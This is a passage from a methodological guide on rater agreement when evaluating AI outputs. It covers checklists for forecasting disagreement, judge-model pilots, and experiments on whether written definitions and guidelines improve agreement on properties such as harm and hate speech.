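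In the last experiment, some people listed their own criteria before rating themselves, which made no difference to their ratings. Others had to use somebody else's list, and they rated themselves lower. Similarly, an evaluator could easily write down what "helpful" means, find the definition sensible, and conclude that everyone means the same. Two colleagues would learn more by writing definitions separately, swapping them, and rating ten answers with each other's.

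### Reading what is there and reading into it

Content analysts, who classify newspaper articles, broadcasts and other messages, have their own way of predicting which properties will be hard to rate. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's *Rethinking Validity and Reliability in Content Analysis* (1999) divides content by how much the reader contributes.

*Manifest content* is on the surface, like the number of words in an answer or the presence of a particular name. Raters mostly just record it, so they disagree mainly when they are tired or careless. A team can therefore improve reliability by giving raters breaks, shortening their tasks or using a computer.

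*Latent pattern content* is also in the text, but raters have to recognise a combination of cues. For example, "I can't help with that" is an obvious cue for refusal, but an AI can also refuse by changing the subject, or apologise and then comply. Raters may notice different cues or combine them differently, so they benefit from rules about which combinations count.

*Projective content* depends on the reader's own ideas. To decide whether the rice answer is harmful, raters use their own beliefs about how people behave and how much risk they should accept, so reliability depends on how many of these beliefs the raters share. Detailed rules can produce agreement, but only by restricting what raters contribute. If the team wants readers' own judgements, it may get more from choosing raters who resemble the intended readers than from adding rules.

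The division is useful because it separates properties that can look equally simple. A rater can judge "contains an apology" or "sounds sincere" in a few seconds, but only the apology is something every rater can find in the text. However, a team can't use the division to predict how much raters will agree, and "latent pattern" covers a wide range of properties. Irony, for instance, may be a pattern of cues or a projection, depending on the reader.

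### Why "obvious" is poor evidence

An evaluator might skip all this because a word's meaning seems obvious. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tested whether people can tell how widely others share their concepts. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half answered about animals and half about politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single target, such as "finch". They answered each question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

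People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so their answers were not random. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people whose answers followed the same pattern. The model adds groups only when the data require them, and it allows for inconsistent answers. They found between 5 and 13 variants of each animal concept in the sample, and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Depending on the word, the chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

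The paper also reports that agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures cannot be simple rates of matching answers, because with two options, random pairs from a large group match at least about half the time, even if the group divides evenly. The 50% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 88%, and the estimates of shared concepts are better evidence of how much people differ.

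In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and disagreed about whether he is interesting. This looks like the pattern in personality judgements, where people agree more on what they can observe than on what they have to evaluate, although judging seals doesn't involve the rater's self-image. The disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals, but either would be a problem for a rating project.

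People were largely unaware of these differences. They typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their estimates rose reliably only when agreement was even higher. Across all levels of agreement, the estimates still tracked the true figures to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

Comparing a finch with a whale is an odd task, and people can differ on it yet pick out the same birds when asked for a finch, so the experiment doesn't show that raters will label ordinary items differently. It does show that people outside the majority think they speak for it nearly as often as people in it. An evaluator who finds the meaning of "harmful" obvious therefore has little evidence that most people share it. Asking others on the same team may not help much if they have shaped each other's intuitions.

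### Five questions to ask about a property

These findings suggest a checklist:

1. Is the evidence in the text, in a source the rater has at hand, or in a future effect?
2. Does the property have one dimension or several?
3. Does its name imply praise or blame?
4. Is there a natural threshold, or does the rater have to choose one?
5. Does the answer depend on who reads the output or who it affects?

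The first and third questions come from the trait studies and from content analysis. The second is included because an ambiguous trait can cover many behaviours, and the others are based on the reasons raters disagree. The checklist combines work on other materials and is not an established instrument. The table applies it to seven properties, named as an evaluator might name them and left undefined.

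| Property | Evidence | Dimensions | Evaluative | Natural threshold | Depends on who is affected | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Text | One | No | None needed | No | Very high agreement |
| Refusal | Text | One | No | Yes, except for partial refusals | No | High |
| Factual error | Source | One, for a single claim | Slightly | Yes | No | High if raters have the source |
| Verbosity | Text, compared with what the reader needs | Two | Yes | No | Yes | Low |
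| Misleadingness | Effect on what a reader believes | One | Yes | No | Yes | Low |
| Harmfulness | Effect on people | Several | Yes | No | Yes | Low |
| Quality | Mixed | Many | Yes | No | Yes | Low |

Several of these forecasts match the ratings already described. In one study, raters never disagreed about refusals, though a program had helped them. Raters agreed almost perfectly on factual errors when they had a verified answer, but their agreement on misleading statements was barely above chance. The low forecast for verbosity also fits, since raters agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness.

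In that comparison, however, the checklist wrongly predicts less agreement on helpfulness than on verbosity, because helpfulness, which is close to overall quality, has at least as many warning signs. It also predicts low agreement on fluency, which is evaluative and has no natural threshold, yet agreement was high. Perhaps praise and blame matter less when raters have learned the same standard, as native speakers have for grammar. The checklist also fails on factual errors in long texts, where each claim has a source and a threshold but raters have to find the errors, because none of its five questions covers how much searching a task requires.

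The results for harm ranged too widely for any single forecast. In the study with the fewest splits, raters used a rubric that had them look for dangerous steps, which they could do from the text without predicting what anyone would do with those steps. The rubric had in effect changed the answer to the checklist's first question. A team should therefore apply the checklist to the question raters will see, and apply it again after writing a definition.

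Even when a property has a natural threshold, raters may not agree on every clear case. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and another 684 used sliders to rate six emotions in the resulting faces. When the researchers combined the sliders into positive and negative feeling, ratings varied most for the ambiguous faces. But on the "happy" slider alone, ratings varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. People can presumably agree that a face is happy and still differ about how happy it is. A team that only needs to separate harmful answers from harmless ones therefore has a reason to ask raters for a yes or no instead of a score.

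#### A check on 14 other concepts

The properties in the table test the checklist only weakly, because their results were known before anyone drew it up. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide a more independent test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all PhD students in political science, each classified 100 texts for each of 14 concepts from published studies, using codebooks with definitions and rules. They did not discuss difficult cases.

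The first question on the checklist roughly divides the concepts into two groups. Seven concern what a text is about, while the other seven seem to depend more on how it presents something, so a reader must infer more.

| Kind of concept | Alpha | Average |
|---|---|---|
| What the text is about | Taxes 0.75; fiscal policy 0.73; finance 0.64; gun control 0.41; fund allocation 0.38; commercial issues 0.37; smoking ban enforcement 0.22 | 0.50 |
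| How the text presents something | Negative campaigning 0.87; moral rhetoric 0.46; climate security 0.43; Western dysfunction 0.39; art of rulership 0.36; an adversary's domestic politics 0.27; emotive rhetoric −0.02 | 0.39 |

The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and sensitive to how the concepts are classified. "Art of rulership" and "an adversary's domestic politics" could just as well count as subjects, and moving them into the first row reduces the gap between the averages from 0.11 to 0.03. The highest alpha is for negative campaigning, which sounds evaluative, and one of the lowest is for smoking ban enforcement, which sounds like a plain matter of topic. These figures also depend on the texts, the codebooks and how rare each concept is. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed on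 more than 85% of texts.

The checklist's clearest success is its forecast of poor agreement on emotive rhetoric. Even with a codebook, the coders agreed on only 53% of the texts, and alpha was slightly below zero. But a team that used only the checklist to decide which properties to define would have ignored smoking ban enforcement and worried about negative campaigning.

To test the checklist properly, researchers could list 30 or more properties and have several people separately answer the five questions about each one. If those people disagree, the checklist itself needs a definition. The researchers would publish their forecasts, then ask one pool of raters to judge the same varied set of outputs for every property without instructions. To be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, the correlation between forecast and agreement would have to reach about 0.36 with 30 properties,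 or about 0.53 with 14. The checklist would also need to do better than an experienced evaluator's guess, which takes less work.

### Predicting which items will split

A team can use forecasts about properties to decide which ones to spend time defining, but not to identify which outputs raters will disagree about. If a program could predict which outputs those are, the team could send them to ten raters and the rest to two.

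Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried this with three large collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity. They trained models to predict, from the text alone, how much the ratings of a comment would vary. The rank correlations between predicted and actual variance were moderate:

| Property | Comments | Average ratings per comment | Rank correlation |
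|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 35,800 | 4 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 5,990 | 11 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Toxicity | 106,000 | About 5 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

Some of the error comes from noise in the measured agreement, not from the models. If people are evenly split between yes and no on a comment, four raters will still all agree one time in eight, and a model that correctly predicted disagreement will be penalized. The correlations were highest for hate speech, where each comment had the most ratings, which fits this explanation. Zhang and Çöltekin also used a fairly small model to represent the text, so a stronger one might do better.

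When the models predicted only whether raters would differ at all on toxicity, they did no better than a program that always predicts disagreement would. They scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Raters differed on around 85% of the comments, so the program would also score 0.92.

A team usually cares most about items on which raters take opposite sides. To measure this, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an *opposition index*:

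Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. One comment in the data criticises men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Three raters scored it 0 and two scored it 2, the maximum, perhaps because some were judging the quoted insults and others the writer's purpose. The index for this comment is 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. It would be 0 if everyone had chosen the middle of the scale, and 1 if the raters had divided evenly between the extremes.

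The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but they underestimated the most polarising ones, typically predicting about 0.4 when the true index was close to 1. Such comments were rare in the training data, and with so few raters a single careless answer can make a comment look polarising. The opposition may also come from the raters themselves, and the models had no information about them.

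In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) modelled four collections of harmful-language ratings, using up to 19 characteristics of the raters as well as more than 300 features of the texts. They modelled the scores people gave, not disagreement, but their results help explain why the text alone is not enough to forecast disagreement. In one collection, hateful words had little effect on younger raters' scores and a larger effect the older the raters were. A comment full of such words may therefore cause disagreement among raters of mixed ages but not among students.

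The patterns also differed between datasets. Two full datasets, one for hate speech and one for offensiveness, shared only one prominent effect, negative sentiment. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, about half of the effects appeared in both. A predictor trained on one project will probably lose some accuracy on the next.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), the length of a text was only weakly related to how far apart raters' scores were, although raters scored longer texts as more subjective on average, with a correlation of 0.34 for length in words. Borgohain and Mariathas also had little success in predicting from the text where raters would disagree in the HealthBench data.

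For comparison, the people in the finch experiment guessed how many others would agree with them, and the rank correlation was 0.45. That is a different task, but it suggests that these programs are not much better than ordinary intuition. Forecasting the average for a property is somewhat easier because random errors on single items largely cancel out, but each property then provides only one data point.

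### Judge models as a cheap pilot

A team could have several judge models rate a sample and see where they disagree, instead of predicting disagreement from features of the text. This costs very little, and the team can repeat it after each change to the instructions. It can replace a small trial with people only if models disagree on the same items as people, and to the same extent.

The best evidence on the first point comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who gave 13 models the same codebooks and texts as the human coders. For each text, they measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. For the seven concepts with higher human agreement, average disagreement among the models was 0.075 on texts where the three coders all agreed and 0.250 on texts where the coders split.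 For the other seven concepts, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that people will disagree. It also predicted splits in a separate group of 165 online workers, but the researchers had given them the texts on which models agreed most and least, which makes the link look stronger than it would in a random sample. The sign is also far from complete. On the texts that divided the human coders, the average model disagreement was about what the measure would show if a large majority of models agreed. For comparison, the measure is 0.26 when two of 13 models dissent.

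The same data are less encouraging on the second point. When three coders answer a yes-or-no question, their average pairwise agreement determines how often they split. They split on about 19% of texts for the concepts with higher agreement and 37% for the others. Combining these rates with the models' figures gives an average disagreement among models of roughly 0.11 for the first group of concepts and 0.14 for the second. Human splits were therefore nearly twice as common in the second group, while disagreement among the models was less than a third higher. This rough calculation suggests that judge models are better at finding difficult texts than difficult properties.

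Agreement among models can sometimes match the overall level of agreement among people. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three judge models rated the stance of 200 answers. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.77, and between two models' scores it was 0.79. Running only the models would have given a good forecast of human agreement on stance, but one match doesn't show that the same method will work for other properties.

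Models often agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it departed from the most common human label. He then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

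n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of independent judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models came from seven developers' model families, so using different developers' models had not made the errors independent.

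The danger in a pilot is that the models will all agree where people would not. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items, and on about 29 of those they chose a different label from most people. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most. Even so, the models' unanimity would hide that disagreement from a team trying to forecast it.

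A pilot with judge models can also wrongly suggest that a property needs a better definition. Boustanifar and Mansouri's models counted badly, so a pilot with them would have suggested this about counting. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so if a judge model's ratings differ greatly from theirs, people's confusion about the property is unlikely to be the cause. A team whose judge models disagree should read the items before rewriting anything.

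One judge model's performance gives only a faint indication of how divided people are. In a study by Subasic and colleagues, the model scored 0.755 on a yes-or-no version of the task when only two of five people had chosen the winning label, and 0.80 when three or four had. Human agreement rose much more between the two groups, from 0.47 to 0.69. The researchers describe the model's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement, but the effect in their figures is modest.

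Letting models express doubt may help. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators could choose between two answers or select "Unknown/Hard to Say". Models and people chose this third option on the same dimensions of the questions. For most models, though, the most common mismatch was that the model chose it when a person picked a side. A model's doubt may therefore indicate that a question is difficult, but not how raters will divide.

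A cautious team can still save money by running several models first. It can read the items they disagree on, fix gaps in the prompts, and remove models that cannot follow the instructions. It should then have two or three people rate a sample that includes items on which all the models agreed. If the people agree on 50 of these items, chosen at random, the true rate of human disagreement on items where the models agree is probably below about 6%. If they disagree on ten of the 50, the team has found, before paying for the full set of ratings, a problem that the model runs did not reveal.

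## Testing whether a written definition helps

A team can use a forecast to guess which properties need a definition, but it has to test whether the definition it has written works. To do this, the team shows the definition to some raters, withholds it from others, and compares how the two groups rate the same items. The clearest experiments of this kind concern hate speech and biased news rather than chatbot answers, but the problem is much the same.

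### Twitter's rule on hateful conduct

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about the refugee crisis by searching for hashtags that people can use as insults. The researchers first tried to label the tweets themselves. Although they knew the published definitions of hate speech, their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38).

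They then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users. A random group of 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

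The definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, and they gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. People without the definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Ross and colleagues concluded that the first group had partly adjusted their own opinions to fit the definition. A simpler explanation may be that the definition was a list of things Twitter does not allow, so people who had just decided that a tweet broke the rule had little reason to say Twitter should leave it up.

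Agreement may have stayed low because the definition replaced one vague term with others. Twitter's rule prohibits, among other things, attacking people directly because of their ethnicity or religion. Ross and colleagues cite "the refugees will live off our money" as an unclear case. A rater who is unsure whether this is hate speech will probably be just as unsure whether it is a direct attack.

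With only 20 tweets, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But the definition hardly changed which tweets raters were most likely to call hate speech. The share of raters who called a tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.895 between the two groups.

### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) added the condition missing from Ross and colleagues' study. They randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts.

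| Question | Material | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters with a short definition agreed with each other no better than raters with none. The two groups tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with the short definition kept using their own views. Detailed guidelines cut the rate at which two raters disagreed from about 27% to 6%.

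The guidelines got raters to agree more on which posts were hateful, but barely changed how many they called hateful. Kappa and percentage agreement together imply that raters called roughly 20% of the posts hateful in the first two groups and 17% in the third, so the improvement was not just a side effect of raters calling fewer posts hateful.

Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate the difference between descriptive and prescriptive rating. In descriptive rating, raters give their own views, so disagreement is part of the result. A kappa of 0.20 then measures how much their views differ, not how well they did their job. In prescriptive rating, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the team should find out which.

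Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers never chose between surveying raters' opinions and having raters apply a standard. The group with the short definition shows how a team can end up with such a dataset by accident. These raters had instructions to apply a standard, but their ratings look like a survey of opinions. A team that had collected only those ratings might have published them as a measure of hate speech "as defined", and no one could have spotted the problem from the labels alone.

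### Twenty-four definitions of bias

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested whether any long definition helps, using 354 people in the United States and 300 news articles. Each person read six articles and rated each one from 1 to 6 for linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

For each kind of bias, the researchers chose three concepts from earlier research and wrote a short and a long definition of each, making 24 definitions. Linguistic bias, for instance, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels. Each person saw only one definition of each kind of bias. For some articles, two to four raters used the same definition, so the researchers could also measure agreement among raters who shared a definition.

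| Kind of bias | Largest gap between concepts, people | Same gap, GPT-4o | Same gap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alpha within one definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Changing the concept shifted the average rating for all four kinds of bias, by up to 0.84 points for linguistic bias. Lengthening the definition detectably changed the average only for linguistic bias, raising it by about a quarter of a point. Alpha was 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones.

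The choice of concept explained only 4.4% of the variation in linguistic ratings and about 1% or less of the variation in the others. Wessel and colleagues call the concept a primary driver of divergence between raters, which is fair for average ratings, but most of the disagreement was between people who had read the same definition. Raters found all 24 definitions about equally clear, so confusion about the wording doesn't explain the disagreement. Asking raters whether a definition is clear is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they agree when they use it.

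Political bias had by far the highest alpha, and Wessel and colleagues suggest that people share an idea of what it is. The choice of articles may have contributed, because the researchers took them from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, so the articles probably differed a lot in political bias. Ratings for gender bias were mostly near the bottom of the scale, so there was less variation for raters to agree about. The alpha for gender bias is also so uncertain (95% interval −0.04 to 0.24) that we can't tell whether gender bias was really harder to rate than linguistic or context bias.

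Changing the concept affected judge models' ratings more than people's. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on gender bias, because it gave almost every article the lowest rating. The researchers think people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models stick more closely to the definition they are given. A team that tests definitions only on judge models will probably overestimate how much a change of wording would affect people's ratings.

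Röttger and colleagues found a jump from 0.15 to 0.78, perhaps because they lengthened the instructions in a different way. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions of bias explained the same concept further and gave examples of it, but deliberately left out edge cases and negative examples. Röttger and colleagues say guidelines should tell raters how to decide between the possible labels.

A longer definition of harm might say that it includes illness, injury and distress, and give food poisoning as an example. Two raters who disagree about the leftover rice answer could read this and still disagree. Guidelines could resolve their disagreement by stating that advice to eat food left out overnight counts as harmful even if most people who follow it will be fine.

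Other differences between the experiments may also matter. One asked for a yes or no about a short post, and the other asked for a score on a whole article. The bias raters also responded to a statement that began "In my opinion", which may have encouraged them to treat the definition as background information. A team that wants raters to apply a standard should not word the question as a request for their opinion.

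### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have used written diagnostic criteria for decades. DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American diagnostic manual, introduced explicit criteria for each disorder, largely so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well clinicians agreed when they used the criteria proposed for the fifth edition. At 11 hospitals and clinics, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient without knowing any earlier diagnosis, then recorded which criteria the patient met. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.46 for schizophrenia. For major depression in adults it was only 0.28, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Clinicians had had years to get used to the depression criteria, which had not changed since the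 previous edition.

Some of this disagreement probably had nothing to do with the wording. Patients may tell two interviewers different things, and many patients had several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnoses depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and PTSD, while the other attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree about PTSD and disagree about everything else. Raters choosing among overlapping labels can disagree in the same way. If some raters mark dangerous medical advice as both "false" and "harmful" while others mark only the more serious fault, the team needs a rule about whether one label excludes the other, because better definitions of the two words will not help.

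Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave doctors written cases to remove the differences between interviews. The 1,038 doctors, in 19 countries, each diagnosed up to two of nine cases using the World Health Organization's ICD-10 categories. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly better.

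Agreement depended heavily on the case. For a straightforward case of depression, 88% of the doctors chose a depressive disorder. But for a case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Under ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence in such cases, but the doctors did not apply this rule consistently. Boberg and colleagues had not told them to work through the criteria step by step. Doctors who know a manual exists may still diagnose from memory and first impressions, and raters given a definition on page one of their instructions may well judge the same way.

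It is harder to say how much the criteria have improved agreement. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a journal editorial, describes the old problem of telling schizophrenia from bipolar disorder as largely solved, though a quarter of the doctors in the later study diagnosed bipolar disorder in another of the schizophrenia cases. In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) noted that the DSM-III trials had achieved an overall kappa of 0.66, and argued that anything below 0.6 was cause for concern. The DSM-5 team replied that clinicians in the older trials had chosen their own patients, and that nobody had made sure the two diagnoses were independent. Both tend to inflate kappa. All these trials measured how much clinicians disagreed when using criteria, but none had a comparison group without them, so they can't show how much the criteria reduced disagreement.

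### A pilot with three groups

A team can run that comparison for its own property before it pays for the full set of ratings:

1. Write a definition and guidelines while looking at one set of items, and set aside other items for the test.
2. Choose about 100 test items, including plenty of borderline cases.
3. Recruit about 30 new raters and randomly give them no definition, the definition alone, or the definition with guidelines.
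4. Have everyone rate all the test items without discussing them, and show each rater a few items twice.
5. Compare both the agreement and the average ratings of the three groups.

The raters should be new because practice and discussion can raise agreement even if the written definition doesn't help. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two co-authors labelled three batches of errors and rewrote their guidelines between batches. They chose the same label 63% of the time in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. The guidelines may have improved, or the two may have learned how each other thought. Separating these effects requires raters who took no part in the discussions. A similar uncertainty applies to NVIDIA's clarified guidelines for HelpSteer2.

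The choice of items matters as much. Röttger and colleagues note that when a dataset contains only clear cases, agreement can be very high with minimal guidelines, so a pilot with easy items will make a definition seem unnecessary. If the property is rare, a random sample will contain few examples of it. Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026), in *From Variance to Invariance*, wanted news articles mainly about the causes of inflation. Only about 10% of their first sample qualified, and they raised this to about 40% by using a language model to select likely articles. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes a more formal method, in which researchers sampled each diagnostic group separately, oversampled patients with rare disorders, and then used weights to estimate the results for the whole clinic.

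#### How many items and raters

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that at least two experts separately rate 40 to 50 articles and then discuss their disagreements. This is a good way to find ambiguities, but the sample is too small to show that a definition raised agreement. In the earlier wordiness example, kappa for the common property had a margin of error of about ±0.12 with two raters and 100 items. The difference in kappa between two such groups would have a margin of about ±0.17, or about ±0.25 with 45 items. For the rare property, the margin would be about ±0.46 even with 100 items.

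The DSM-5 trials show that estimating agreement precisely takes a large sample. At the Houston site, 264 patients had two interviews each, and the 95% interval for agreement on depression still ran from 0.13 to 0.36. For mild brain injury, which was rarer, it ran from 0.13 to 0.55.

Rating projects can reduce the uncertainty more cheaply by having more raters judge each item, which is difficult with psychiatric patients. Ten raters form 45 pairs per item. An eccentric rater is in two thirds of the pairs in a group of three, but only a fifth in a group of ten. If the difference between two groups' rates of disagreement varied across items with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average difference over 100 items would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of raters. The gap between guidelines and a short definition in the hate speech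 experiment was 21 points.

Having 30 raters each rate 100 items produces 3,000 ratings, which is a lot for a pilot but reasonable for a project that will buy 50,000. A team that can afford only two groups should probably drop the one with the short definition, since neither hate speech experiment found that a short definition helped.

#### Reading the results

What counts as high agreement depends on the decision, so the team should choose a level before it sees the data.

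| No definition | Definition | Guidelines | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Raters already share a standard | Leave the property undefined if the average ratings also match |
| Low | High | High | The word had several senses and the definition chose one | Use the definition |
| Low | Low | High | Raters needed decisions about particular kinds of case | Use the guidelines, or collect personal views instead |
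| Low | Low | Low | Gaps in the prompts or guidelines, careless rating, or opposed values | Read the disputed items and ask raters for their reasons |
| High | Low | Any | The definition is confusing or conflicts with ordinary usage | Rewrite it or drop it |

Comparing average ratings can reveal a change that doesn't show up in how closely raters agree. If raters agree closely both with and without a definition, but one group calls 30% of answers harmful and the other calls 10% harmful, the definition has changed the property being rated. Some teams want that change, but it is a mistake if the team only meant to write down the ordinary meaning of "harmful".

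When agreement stays low even with guidelines, someone usually has to read the disputed items one by one, because a definition can remove only some causes of disagreement. Huang and colleagues traced errors in their pilot to guidelines that left boundaries unclear, raters who misunderstood correct definitions, and definitions that careful readers could interpret in more than one way. More training may fix the misunderstandings, but the other two problems require changes to the written guidelines.

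#### When to stop revising

Early revisions to guidelines can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated premise, alpha for three raters rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third. The sharpest rise came after the team added a rule about which content counted as controversial. The team later noticed that one rater made more errors towards the end of each set, apparently from fatigue, which revising the guidelines would not have fixed. They left that rater out of the final phase.

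It makes sense to stop revising the definition when agreement is high enough for the decision, or when another revision no longer raises it on new items. The remaining disagreement may also be confined to a few kinds of case. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers judged whether adjectives in biomedical writing were promotional. Discussion resolved most of their disagreements, but "emerging" and "latest" remained difficult because the guidelines were not enough to classify them. A team can then send the difficult cases to a panel or report them separately, which takes less work than revising the guidelines again.

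The team should also stop rewriting a guideline if raters can explain it correctly but say they think it is wrong. At that point the team has to decide whose view to use. Before reporting a final figure, the team should test the last version on items that were not used in any revision. A team that keeps revising until one set of items gives a good result will overestimate how well the guidelines work on other items.

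### Examples, checklists and comparisons

Writing good guidelines is slow, so teams often look for something easier to give raters.

Worked examples are the most common choice. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had online workers mark the words in 100 film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. Some workers got only vague instructions to mark words that supported the verdict, and others also saw four worked examples. Another group got a specific test, to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the reviewer's opinion.

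Examples that highlighted whole phrases led workers to mark 45% of the words on average, compared with 36% for examples that highlighted single words. But the examples did not make workers agree with each other more. Agreement was highest among workers with the removal test. This suggests that a definition works better when it gives raters something to do than when it describes the property in other words, as Twitter's rule did. Most of these results did not hold for a second dataset of common-sense questions, where agreement was already higher.

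Raters can be required to follow past decisions, rather than use them only as illustrations of a rule. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this with 95 people from three Reddit communities and two groups with different experiences of online abuse. For each new comment, software found the 15 most similar comments that the group had already judged. Participants marked which of these were similar enough to serve as precedents, and the past decisions on those comments determined the decision on the new one. Other participants used written rules instead.

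In four of the five groups, participants matched the group's real decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often when they had to follow past cases than when they used written rules. When they saw the same cases but could decide as they liked, they did no better than with rules. In the fifth group, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, the cases helped only when participants were free to depart from them.

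Chen and Zhang measured how well decisions matched the group's past decisions, not how well raters agreed with each other. Two raters can still choose different precedents. The method also needs settled cases, so a team with a new property to rate has to decide many cases itself before raters can follow them, which is much of the work of writing guidelines.

A checklist splits a property into narrower questions. To judge whether an answer about food is harmful, a team could ask raters whether it recommends eating something that safety advice says to throw away, and whether it leaves out a warning for people at high risk. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which raters mark only which guidelines apply to an item, and a fixed rule that they never see turns those marks into a label.

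This would show exactly where raters disagree and let the team change the rule later without paying for new ratings. It might also stop raters from deciding first and looking for a reason afterwards, as some of the doctors may have done with the written cases. Ruggeri and colleagues give no agreement figures, so these benefits are still theoretical.

HealthBench provides indirect evidence that narrow questions don't guarantee agreement. Its physicians judged one written criterion at a time and still disagreed on 22.5% of cases. No comparison group judged the responses as a whole, so we can't tell whether judging one criterion at a time improved agreement.

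Combining a rater's answers into one label can also create disagreement. Suppose an output counts as harmful if a rater says yes to any of four questions. Consider outputs on which two raters never both say yes to the same question, but disagree on each question 5% of the time, independently. They will reach different verdicts on about 18% of those outputs. A team that uses a checklist should therefore measure agreement on the final label as well as on each question.

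Pairwise comparison doesn't require a threshold, so raters who differ only in strictness will agree about which of two answers is worse. It doesn't resolve disagreements between raters who weigh considerations differently, like those in the two preference datasets who disagreed about how long a response should be. People can also find it hard to choose consistently between two reasonable replies.

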